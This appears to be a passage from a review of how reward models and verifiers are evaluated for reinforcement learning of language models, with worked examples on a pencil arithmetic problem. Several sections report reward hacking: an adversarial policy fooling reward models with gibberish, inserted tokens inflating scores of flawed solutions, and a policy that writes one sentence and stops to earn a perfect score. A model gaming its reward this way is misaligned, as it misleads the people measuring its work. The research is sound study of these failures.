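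Yan and colleagues also tested whether better verifiers produce better policies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems, using a different verifier in each run, and tested each resulting policy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% |
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 67.0% |
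| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% |

Training with gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B produced significant gains. Yan and colleagues warn that judges with lower scores may make the policy worse, because they assign so many incorrect rewards.

Five verifiers are too few to establish a minimum safe accuracy, and a verifier's overall score can be a poor guide to how well it suits a particular use. The program math-verify scored 67.0% overall, but 85.6% on numerical answers, 55.0% on multiple-choice questions and 51.6% on answers in words. It is therefore a better verifier for training on problems with numerical answers than its overall score indicates.

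### Whether the scores predict the trained policy

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model before running reinforcement learning. This works only if reward models with higher scores produce better policies, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Liu, Yao and colleagues took four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and used each to train a policy with PPO. The correlation between RM-Bench score and the policy's results on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They call the RM-Bench correlation strong in their abstract, which overstates it, because the benchmark accounts for about 30% of the variation in results (0.55 squared) and the p-value misses the usual 0.05 threshold. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code varies little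 in style.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n selection by generating 16 answers to each prompt in seven test sets and using 113 reward models to select among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. The relationship was weaker when they trained policies using PPO with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built on a different model from the one being trained.

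Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, subtitled "Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?", examined the question in a controlled setting. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they calculated

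(gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score).

A proxy reward model can be judged by the gain in gold score from training on it, divided by the gain from training on the gold model. If training on the proxy raises the gold score from 2 to 5 and training on the gold model raises it from 2 to 6, the ratio is 3/4, or 0.75. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

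To see why, Wen, Lou and colleagues considered the simplest kind of error, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, with variances σ_r² for the true reward and σ² for the noise, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

s = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

points of true reward. The expected ranking accuracy also depends only on s, and a standard result for normal distributions gives it as 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π. An accuracy of 75% therefore means that half of any gain in proxy reward is real, and an accuracy of 90% that about nine tenths is.

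In this model the true reward always rises with the proxy, though more slowly. Some of the experiments behaved that way: with one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under any proxy, even when best-of-n selection used many samples. With another, it eventually fell under nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar. Independent noise cannot produce such a decline, so the errors must have been concentrated among the answers that the proxy scored highest. An average over all test pairs does not show this. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware ranking accuracy is one attempt to correct for the problem.

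To find out which test pairs are most informative, Wen, Lou and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt by gold score and built tests from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n selection, accuracy predicted results best when the better answer came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the most useful pairs compared a high-ranked answer with one from the middle. On the pencil problem, comparing 370 with 380 would therefore be more useful for PPO than comparing 380 with 79. They suggest that errors near the top matter more for PPO because it moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers.

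### Judging a benchmark by over-optimisation

Kim and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by measuring over-optimisation first and then looking for a cheap test that predicts it. They used 14 public reward models and two policies on mathematics problems, where an answer key supplies the true reward. For each reward model they carried out best-of-n selection with n up to 1,024. They plotted the proxy and true rewards of the selected answers against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted a curve to each. Their degree of over-optimisation, γ, is

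γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve).

A γ of 0 means that the proxy follows the true reward exactly. If the area between the curves is 1 and the area under the true-reward curve is 4, γ is 0.25. Lower values correlated with better results from both best-of-n selection and PPO, but measuring γ for one reward model requires more than 500,000 scored answers.

Kim and colleagues therefore built 16 versions of a benchmark from the same problems and compared how well each predicted γ. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explains, for eight of the versions and one of the policies:

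| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, human-written | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, human-written | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
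| Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.41 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

They draw three conclusions about benchmark design. First, correct and wrong answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, r² rose from 0.25 to 0.82 with the same pool of wrong answers. Second, a benchmark should make several comparisons per problem, since going from one wrong answer to three raised r² from 0.82 to 0.92. Third, the answers should come from many different models, since three restyled versions of a single wrong answer gave an r² of only 0.21.

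The version with three styles on each side resembles RM-Bench, and its r² of 0.41 suggests that RM-Bench is better at diagnosing style bias than at predicting over-optimisation. In a further test on safety, RM-Bench scores correlated strongly and negatively with the results of best-of-n selection, but Kim and colleagues caution that those results were unstable because a language model judged them.

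The wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by various models, matched to the correct answers in style. The experiment therefore supports removing style cues, but it does not test whether using wrong answers with a single altered digit would predict γ even better.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to maximise its correlation with γ. Versions that predicted γ better also predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point, after which the relationship reversed. One version with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83%. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A more specific reason is that they calculated γ from best-of-n selection, so a benchmark tuned to γ is tuned to that method. Requiring every correct answer to outscore every wrong one predicted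 best-of-n results well. For PPO, where the policy learns from many graded scores, the average over all pairs predicted results better.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared different ranges of reward models. Malik and colleagues tested 113, from poor to excellent, and a wide range makes a correlation easier to see. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked at top models and found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the results of RLHF. That is compatible with Malik and colleagues' PPO results, in which scores on their benchmark could be used to identify bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a similar finding from RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios, where accuracy on pairs was only weakly related to the quality of the resulting policy.

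The optimisation method also matters. Best-of-16 selection can only choose among the starting policy's own answers, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. At n = 1,024 the limit is 5.9. PPO changes the policy itself, and Wen, Lou and colleagues ran it with no KL penalty, so their policies could reach answers unlike anything in the test set. Malik and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05, which may partly explain why their decent reward models all gave similar results.

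Differences in data and policy also contribute. Wen, Lou and colleagues built all ten reward models from the same base model as the policy and varied only the label noise, so they avoided the mismatch between reward model and policy that spoiled some of Malik and colleagues' runs. Results also depend on the prompts. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics but only 0.15 with PPO results. They suspect that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO.

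Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to copy the training recipe of the top reward model on the leaderboard and apply it to the model they intend to train, rather than simply downloading that reward model.

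## Finding ranking failures by probing and adversarial testing

A benchmark score shows little about why a reward model ranks one answer above another. If a reward model scores 370 above 380 on the pencil problem, it may have detected the wrong subtraction or responded to a difference in wording. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing one part of the input and scoring it again. They can also search for wrong answers with high scores, look inside the model for signals of whether an answer is correct, or test the model on answers from the policy it will train.

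### Changing the question or the solution

In a controlled edit, the tester knows in advance how the change affects correctness. If the pencil question changes from 17 boxes to 19, the answer 370 becomes wrong and its score should fall. If the score barely moves, the reward model is not comparing the solution with the question.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, edited the inputs of mathematics reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, randomly changed its numbers, or cut steps from the solution. Removing the question changed the scores least, and cutting the solution down to its final answer changed them most. Among the edits to the question, changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on school word problems.

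They also used the edited inputs for best-of-n selection. A 1-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and the reward model chose one. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers, in percent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Without selection, accuracy was 24.8%.

| What the reward model received | Model scoring whole solutions | Model scoring steps |
|---|---|---|
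| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Full solution, no question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Full solution, question from another problem | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. When the question was removed, the gain from selecting with the model that scores whole solutions fell from 10.4 points to 7.4. But many errors can be spotted without the question. For example, "408 − 38 = 380" is wrong whatever the problem was. A reader needs the question only for errors such as copying 27 boxes instead of 17.

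The last row also fits a more favourable reading, that these two reward models did compare the solution with the question when a question was present. When the question belongs to another problem, every solution is wrong, so a reward model that uses the question should not favour the solutions that were originally correct. Selection should then do no better than chance, and this is what happened.

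The result for the first half of the solution is more directly relevant to near-correct answers. When given only the first half of each solution, the model that scores whole solutions kept 7.8 of its 10.4 points. On the pencil problem, the solutions ending in 370 and 380 differ only in the final subtraction, so they would be identical without their endings. A reward model can therefore provide most of the benefit of selection on these benchmarks without checking the last step.

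Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, edited inputs to two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. Both give scores between 0 and 1. The average changes were:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
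| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Both models ignored rewording, as they should. Skywork's smaller reaction to an unfounded assumption looks like a failure, but may partly reflect what it predicts. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, while Skywork's estimates the chance that the solution will succeed. In one published example, the inserted text assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not change the final answer. The averages also hide a split in Qwen's results, where the score fell by a full point for some of these solutions and hardly at all for many others. (For questions swapped between problems, the paper's text and its summary table disagree about which model reacted more strongly.)

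### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

A rewrite, the opposite of a controlled edit, changes the wording but not the meaning, so the ranking should stay the same.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to answer pairs from RewardBench and tested ten of that benchmark's top reward models. Some rewrites were mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation or putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated everyday noise, with typos, paraphrases, or repeated translation into Spanish and back. Most changed both answers in the same way, so they gave no reason to reverse the ranking, even when they made the text uglier.

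In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from more than 95% to 73%, so the format determined the ranking on at least 22% of the pairs. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate lost its lead after 18 of the 28 rewrites.

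They also trained their own reward model in the standard way. On ordinary chat pairs, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% after rewriting. On Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with subtler differences between answers, it fell from 70.6% to 54.1%. Because guessing scores 50%, the rewrites removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on the ordinary pairs and four fifths of it on Chat Hard.

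Paraphrasing alone lowered results by only 5.0 points on ordinary chat and 6.6 on Chat Hard, so much of the overall drop came from stranger changes that a policy might never produce. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not strictly guarantee that the machine-written paraphrases kept the original meaning. This matters most for close pairs, because a paraphrase can remove the detail that made one answer better, leaving the two equally good.

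Some rewrites changed the scores drastically but kept the ranking. Ranking accuracy doesn't register such changes, but they can affect reinforcement learning.

A failure on this test shows that the ranking depends on something other than meaning. A pass is weaker evidence, because a reward model that always scores 380 above 370, regardless of wording, also passes.

### Searching for wrong answers that score high

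Edits and rewrites test only for weaknesses a researcher has thought of. An automated search can find others by looking for bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy for this purpose. It wrote answers for two reward models, the target R₁ and a second one, R₂, used for comparison. As long as the target scored an answer above the average for that prompt, the policy received

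R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y),

with λ set to about 10. An answer below that average received less than any answer above it. The policy therefore learned to write answers that the target scored well and the second model scored very badly.

An attack succeeded if the target scored the policy's answer above an ordinary one and a judge ranked them the other way round. These are the success rates, in percent, with three kinds of judge:

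| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

By comparison, training a policy on the target's score alone, for three times the usual number of steps, succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time according to human annotators, who judged 50 samples per method. That policy often produced good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. The 24% from Llama 405B may understate the problem, since a language-model judge can be fooled too, perhaps more easily when it is from the same model family as the target.

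The successful attacks were odd answers rather than near-correct ones. Depending on the target, they repeated the prompt, contained gibberish in the middle of a long text, or had no punctuation. The search favours such answers because its reward rises when the second model gives a low score. Suppose both reward models give the 380 answer a score of 1.5. With λ = 10, the policy receives 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. For a garbled answer that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second model, it receives 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. The search therefore steers away from errors that both models share, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

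Disagreement between reward models is a poor detector of subtle errors for another reason. In a simulation with a gold model, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and true quality among a policy's ordinary answers, but a correlation of −0.70 among the answers from the search. Two reward models may disagree strongly about gibberish, but a small disagreement over an ordinary-looking solution is weak evidence of whether it is right.

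A search for near-correct errors needs an independent check on correctness, such as the answer key that Di and colleagues used to find their plausible wrong solutions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a game that also searches for such errors. A generator alters a correct step to make it wrong, and wins if the process reward model still accepts the step. On the pencil problem, it might change "408 − 38 = 370" to "408 − 38 = 380". Developers can also train the reward model on the answers from such a search.

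Tiwari and colleagues searched more directly, using the reward model's gradients to find a sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when inserted into them. They optimised the sequence on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on eight from AIME 2025. For Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, the average score on the unseen solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.924, though the reasoning was as flawed as before. The average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 for the 7-billion-parameter version, and fell from 0.287 to 0.245 for Qwen's model.

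Such inserted tokens do not read like natural text, so Tiwari and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training would reveal weaknesses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, using only the smaller Skywork model's score as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

To see what had earned the reward, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The starting policy had averaged 0.246, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

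The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the policy had also learned to write mathematical content that scored better without being correct. The test was harsh because such a small policy solves almost no AIME problems, so even a perfect checker would have had few correct solutions to reward. The result might be less extreme on problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

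Language-model judges are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that larger judges are not reliably safer.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

When a reward model scores a wrong answer of 380 as high as the correct answer of 370, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected the error without lowering the score. Researchers can investigate which happened with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text.

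To train a probe, researchers run the frozen model on answers known to be right or wrong and record a hidden state h for each. They then fit weights v and a constant c so that σ(v · h + c) predicts the probability that the answer is correct, and test the probe on new answers. If the probe predicts well, the hidden states contain information associated with correctness.

The last layer of a reward model is also a weighted sum, r = w · h + b, but its weights are learned from preference data. Suppose h consists of two numbers, one that tracks correct arithmetic and one that tracks a numbered layout. The 370 solution has h = (1, 0) and the 380 solution has h = (0, 1). With w = (0.2, 0.7) and b = 0, the reward model gives 370 a score of 0.2 and 380 a score of 0.7. A probe that uses only the first number separates the two solutions perfectly, so h contains the information needed to rank them correctly,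 but the last layer gives it too little weight.

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) found a gap of this kind in models that answer questions. They gave Qwen3.5-9B logic problems whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". A probe recovered the right answer for 97% of familiar-looking problems and 83% of problems with unfamiliar vocabulary. The model's scores for the three answers were right only 33% of the time, which is chance, and on the unfamiliar problems they favoured "unknown" in 999 of 1,000 cases. Adding a fixed correction to each answer's score, fitted without using the correct answers, raised accuracy on those problems to 60%. The scores therefore contained much of the relevant information, but a constant bias towards "unknown" outweighed it.

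It is less certain how much information about correctness hidden states contain. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive result from probing six models that write long chains of reasoning. The probes read the hidden state after each intermediate answer and were measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). Most probes had an AUC above 0.7, the best exceeded 0.9, and many were linear. Using a probe to decide when the model should stop reasoning reduced token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

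The probes transferred well between similar tasks but poorly to different ones. With one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.83 on school word problems, while one trained on word problems scored only 0.56 on logic questions. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports a similar signal within mathematics, where a linear classifier identified correct reasoning about 80% of the time. The paper's method uses the hidden states as a reward model that needs little compute.

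Later studies measured how much a probe adds to what an observer could learn without one. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) compares error detectors that use information from the model's output, with and without hidden states. Adding hidden states raised the AUC by 0.0016 to 0.0596 in four tests. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best prompt-only baseline.

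These findings are compatible with the 2025 result, because a probe can predict correctness far better than chance and still add little information beyond the model's visible confidence. The signal can also stop being useful when the answers change format. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used short answers to science questions to fit a method that scores answers by their hidden states. They then used it to choose among five freely written answers to each trivia question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer, although perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference in format.

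A probe can also reach a high AUC by detecting features of the question rather than errors in the answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes on models' representations of questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard evaluations, a probe of the model's own representations did no better than a probe of another model's. Such a probe may mostly detect hard questions, which helps predict errors but cannot separate 370 from 380 as answers to the same question. A probe for near-correct answers needs to be trained and tested on pairs of answers to the same question that differ only in the error.

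Almost all of this research is on models that answer questions, and few studies directly test whether a reward model's hidden states distinguish correct answers from near-correct ones. The closest work is *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026), which argues that a single score discards information in the reward model's hidden states and uses those states to refine the advantages in policy training. It does not show that the discarded information includes whether an answer is correct.

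Probing a reward model on matched pairs would help developers decide what to fix. If the probe separated 370 from 380 but the reward score did not, retraining the final layer might be enough. If the probe also failed, developers would have reason to suspect the model's representations. Xie and colleagues found that these are very similar for answers that share most of their text.

### Testing on the policy's own answers

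A fixed set of test answers may soon stop resembling what the policy writes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined how a verifier's accuracy depends on the model that wrote the answers. The study used 15 models, each as both answer writer and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The verifiers had no reference answer and reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting a solution.

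According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted (its false positive rate) rose from 32% to 83% as the model that wrote them grew stronger. This is likely because a strong model's wrong answers are more often near-correct, with sound reasoning around a small error.

The verifier accepts 32% of the weak writer's wrong answers and 83% of the strong writer's. Suppose that it accepts 90% of correct answers from both, and that the weak writer is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%. Then 65% of the weak writer's accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 points, compared with 81% of the strong writer's, a gain of one point. The verifier is also much less useful as a training reward for the strong writer. On average, the reward is 0.58 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones with the weak writer (0.90 − 0.32), but only 0.07 higher with the strong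 one (0.90 − 0.83).

Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers caught, which suggests that strong models' errors aren't harder to see just because they occur on harder problems. Difficulty mainly affected how verifiers judged correct answers. According to the figures Gupta and Joshi give, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

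The experiment compared different models, so it only suggests what happens as a single policy improves. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer who tests a verifier once, on answers from the starting policy, may badly underestimate its later error rate. A safer approach is to sample new answers at intervals during training, check some of the highest-scoring ones by hand or against an answer key, and measure the false positive rate again. An audit before training is still useful, because how often an error occurs and how much reward it earns can help predict the damage.

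### When a search finds no errors

One wrong answer that outscores a correct one proves that the reward model can mis-rank, but a search that finds no such answer is evidence only about the kinds of answer it covered.

If a tester draws 300 random answers from the policy and finds no overrated wrong answers, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper 95% limit is about 3/300). But if the rate were 0.1%, the tester would still find none 74% of the time. At that rate, best-of-n selection with n = 1,024 would have a 64% chance of drawing at least one such answer, and would select it if its score were high enough. Reinforcement learning could make these errors more common.

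A directed search can find rarer errors, but when it finds none, the result is harder to interpret. Bukharin and colleagues could no longer attack their reward model successfully after two rounds of retraining it on the answers they had found. This is good evidence that they had fixed the weaknesses their method could detect, but almost no evidence about near-correct answers that both reward models overrate, because the method was designed to avoid those answers.

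Qwen's process reward model withstood the gradient search but still failed in training. When Tiwari and colleagues used its score as the only reward, the policy reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This worked because the reward was the lowest score of any step, and a solution with no mathematics contains no wrong step. The gradient search could only add tokens to flawed solutions, so the flawed steps remained and kept the score down, whereas the policy could leave them out.

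## Which scoring errors attract the policy during gradient training

An overrated answer damages the policy only if training makes the policy give it more often. Whether that happens depends on the answer's score, how common the answer already is, and what the policy's other answers score. Shang and colleagues worked out the effects of scoring errors in a simplified policy and found that some errors are harmful, some make no difference, and some speed up learning.

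### How fast an answer gains probability

A softmax policy gives each answer a number called a logit. The answer's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all answers. In the simplified policy, each answer is described by a fixed list of numbers called features. The logit is a weighted sum of these features, and training changes only the weights.

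Suppose first that the features are orthonormal, which means that each list has length 1 and no two lists overlap. Training on one answer then has no direct effect on another's logit. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

π(y) · A(y),

its probability times its advantage. A common answer with a modest advantage can therefore grow much faster than a rare answer with a large one.

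In a hard version of the pencil problem, the policy gives the correct answer, 370, with probability 0.02 and the near-correct answer, 380, with probability 0.30. A hundred other wrong answers share the remaining 0.68. The scores are 1 for the correct answer, 0.8 for the near-correct one and −1 for the rest, so the average reward is −0.42. The correct answer's advantage is 1.42, and its logit grows at 0.02 × 1.42 = 0.028. The near-correct answer has a smaller advantage, 1.22, but its logit grows at 0.30 × 1.22 = 0.366, about 13 times as fast.

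An answer gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the average logit, weighted by probability:

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · [π(y) · A(y) − Σ π(z)² · A(z)].

The sum over all answers is 0.108 here. The correct answer has the highest score, but its probability falls because its logit grows at only 0.028.

If the reward model gives the near-correct answer −1 instead of 0.8, the average reward drops to −0.96. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.96, and every other answer has −0.04. The table compares the initial rates, with time measured as training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

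| Answer | Logit growth, 380 scored 0.8 | Change in probability, 380 scored 0.8 | Logit growth, 380 scored −1 | Change in probability, 380 scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (370) | +0.028 | −0.0016 | +0.039 | +0.0008 |
| Near-correct (380) | +0.366 | +0.077 | −0.012 | −0.0027 |
| Other wrong answers | −0.004 each | −0.076 in total | −0.0003 each | +0.0019 in total |

When the near-correct answer scores 0.8, its probability rises to 95%, by which time the correct answer's probability has fallen from 2% to about 0.16%. When the near-correct answer scores −1 instead, the correct answer reaches a probability of 90% within about 35 units of time.

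If the answer 380 really deserves 0.8, the accurate score holds the policy back and the wrong score of −1 helps it. Under the wrong score, the true reward falls slightly before it improves, because the policy gives up a fairly good answer before it has found the best one. If 380 is worthless, −1 is the right score and 0.8 is the error.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) provides some evidence that real language models behave this way. It compared the probabilities of correct solutions to 800 problems before and after GRPO training. Training mostly raised the probabilities of solutions that were already likely and rarely raised those of the least likely ones.

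### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use these growth rates to classify errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best answer | The policy can reach the bad answer | Harmful: training can favour the bad answer permanently |
| A bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer | The bad answer starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful: the policy can stall on the bad answer |
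| An answer gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | It is not the best answer | Usually benign: the answer does not gain probability |
| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Its starting probability is low enough for the length of training | Benign: the policy ends up almost the same |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score | It starts out more likely than the best answer | Beneficial: the policy does not stall on it |

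A reward model can therefore do harm even if it never scores a wrong answer above a correct one. In the worked example, if the answer 380 is worthless, a reward model that scores it 0.8 still ranks the correct answer above every wrong one, but training on that score lowers the correct answer's probability.

Ranking a plainly wrong answer above a near-correct one may do no harm. Suppose a stronger policy gives 370 with probability 30%, 380 with 20% and 79 with 50%, and the scores are 1.0, −1.0 and −0.8. If 380 deserves partial credit, the reward model is wrong to rank 79 above it. But the average reward is −0.3, so both answers have negative advantages and lose probability. 79 loses it faster because it is more common. Under exact gradients the average proxy reward never falls, so an answer that starts below the average stays below it.

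The same scores are harmful if the policy is weak. If it answers 370 with probability 0.01, 380 with probability 0.29 and 79 with probability 0.70, the average reward is −0.84. The plainly wrong answer, 79, now has a small positive advantage of 0.04. Because the policy gives it so often, its logit grows faster than that of the correct answer, 370 (0.028 compared with 0.018).

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO gives a failed answer a positive advantage whenever it beats a poor group average, which is most likely early in training and on hard problems. CoRPO instead subtracts the higher of the group average and a fixed minimum score for correctness, so answers below the minimum never get a positive advantage. Models trained this way on code did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on mathematics did better on code.

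The method cannot help if a near-correct answer scores above the minimum. It also would not change the outcome in the exact-gradient examples above, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Any benefit must come from how real algorithms learn from small groups of samples.

### Stalling on a mediocre answer

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem assumes orthonormal features and one best answer, one mediocre answer and a set of equally bad ones. It compares how long the policy takes to bring its expected true reward close to that of the best answer, starting from the same point. If p is the best answer's starting probability, the times are

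- at least C₁ · p^(−14/13) with accurate scores;
- at most C₂ · p^(−1) if the mediocre answer scores as low as the bad ones.

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the rewards and on how close the policy has to get. As p approaches zero, the difference between the two times grows without limit.

In the proof, while the mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, its logit grows faster and the best answer loses probability, until the mediocre answer has nearly all of it. The average reward is then almost equal to the mediocre answer's reward, so that answer has almost no advantage left. The policy stalls because the best answer, though it still has a clear advantage, is so rare that its logit barely grows. For instance, at a probability of 0.0001 and an advantage of 0.2, its logit grows at a rate of 0.00002. If the mediocre answer scores low instead, its advantage is negative throughout,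 and the best answer gains probability from the start.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than "arbitrarily long" may suggest, because the ratio between the two times grows only as p^(−1/13), up to constants. Doubling the ratio requires shrinking p by a factor of about 8,000. The actual stall may be longer than the theorem guarantees, since the first time is only a lower bound.

The theorem also requires extreme starting conditions. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The mediocre answer therefore starts with more than 90%. The worked example follows the same equations but falls outside the theorem because its mediocre answer starts at 30%.

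The stall also occurs in simulations under milder conditions. Shang and colleagues trained a policy with five possible answers, using the same three reward levels. The mediocre answer started at 50% probability and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. In each case, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled, and it stalled longest when the best answer started at 5%. When the mediocre answer scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The pattern was the same when the policy learned from sampled answers instead of exact gradients.

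### When the correct and near-correct answers are similar

Orthonormal features are a poor description of two solutions that share hundreds of tokens and differ in one digit. In a neural network, an update that makes one of them more likely will probably make the other more likely too. For general features, the logit of answer y grows at

Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where φ(z) is the list of features for answer z. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how much two lists overlap and is zero for unrelated answers.

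Suppose that the inner product between the correct and near-correct answers is 0.9, that each list still has length 1, and that the other answers remain unrelated. With the near-correct answer scored 0.8, the correct answer's logit now grows at

0.028 + 0.9 × 0.366 = 0.358.

The average logit grows at 0.122, so the correct answer's probability initially rises at 24% per unit of time instead of falling. When the near-correct answer is scored −1, the correct answer's logit grows at only 0.028 and its probability rises at about 2%. The low score, which helped in the earlier case, here slows the correct answer's initial rise by a factor of about eleven.

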